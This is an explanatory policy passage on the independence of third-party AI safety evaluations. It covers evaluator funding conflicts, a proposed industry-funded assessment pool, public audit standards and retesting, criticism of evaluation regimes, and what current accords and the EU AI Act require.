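Evaluators who depend on a developer's fees have a reason to avoid offending it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically push findings in management's favour. Its best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper proposes a shared fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company, and an independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to leave a company after working with it for a set period.

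A shared fund would break the direct link between a company and its evaluator. The industry would still have some influence, because the companies together would provide most of the money and could threaten to stop. The fund also could not change the developers' control over access, which is their other source of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

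### Public standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that even the fuller safety frameworks developers had recently published sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Public standards could settle in advance what an evaluator may see, how long the work should take and what happens to the results, so that evaluators don't each have to negotiate these terms with a much more powerful company.

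*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes one version of this. When an evaluation reveals a problem, the developer would have to submit a written account of what it did and why to the evaluator and a supervising body. The evaluator would then test again, including for any new faults the fix caused. The developer and the supervising body would receive the full report, while businesses that use the model would receive the findings relevant to them. This process would supply the record that Casper and colleagues mostly failed to find, and the retest would show whether the fix works.

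Standards can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. An official certificate might shield a developer from criticism without making its model safer. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so supporters of outside assessment take this risk seriously too.

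*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the whole approach, arguing that evaluators let companies carry on until someone proves a particular system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove it is safe. It cites AISI's own statement that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The paper is right about what these tests can't do. But companies can't prove a frontier model safe either, so shifting the burden of proof would in practice mean halting development, at least for now. People who accept that conclusion have reason to reject evaluation as a substitute, but evaluations are still useful to those who expect development to continue, because they find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

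### What the rules require

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It includes a voluntary promise to monitor their systems' capabilities and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. A company could keep this promise by using an evaluator that doesn't meet several of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions.

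NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them. Koivula and Tlaie write that the Code of Practice requires independent assessment in certain situations. The two accounts are compatible because the Code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

Kokotajlo wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported at the end of September that no such law existed, although the Center for Democracy and Technology counts recent state laws among efforts to make outside assessment more formal. AISI, which produced the Zero Energy and supply-chain results, has no legal right to the models it tests, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop providing models.
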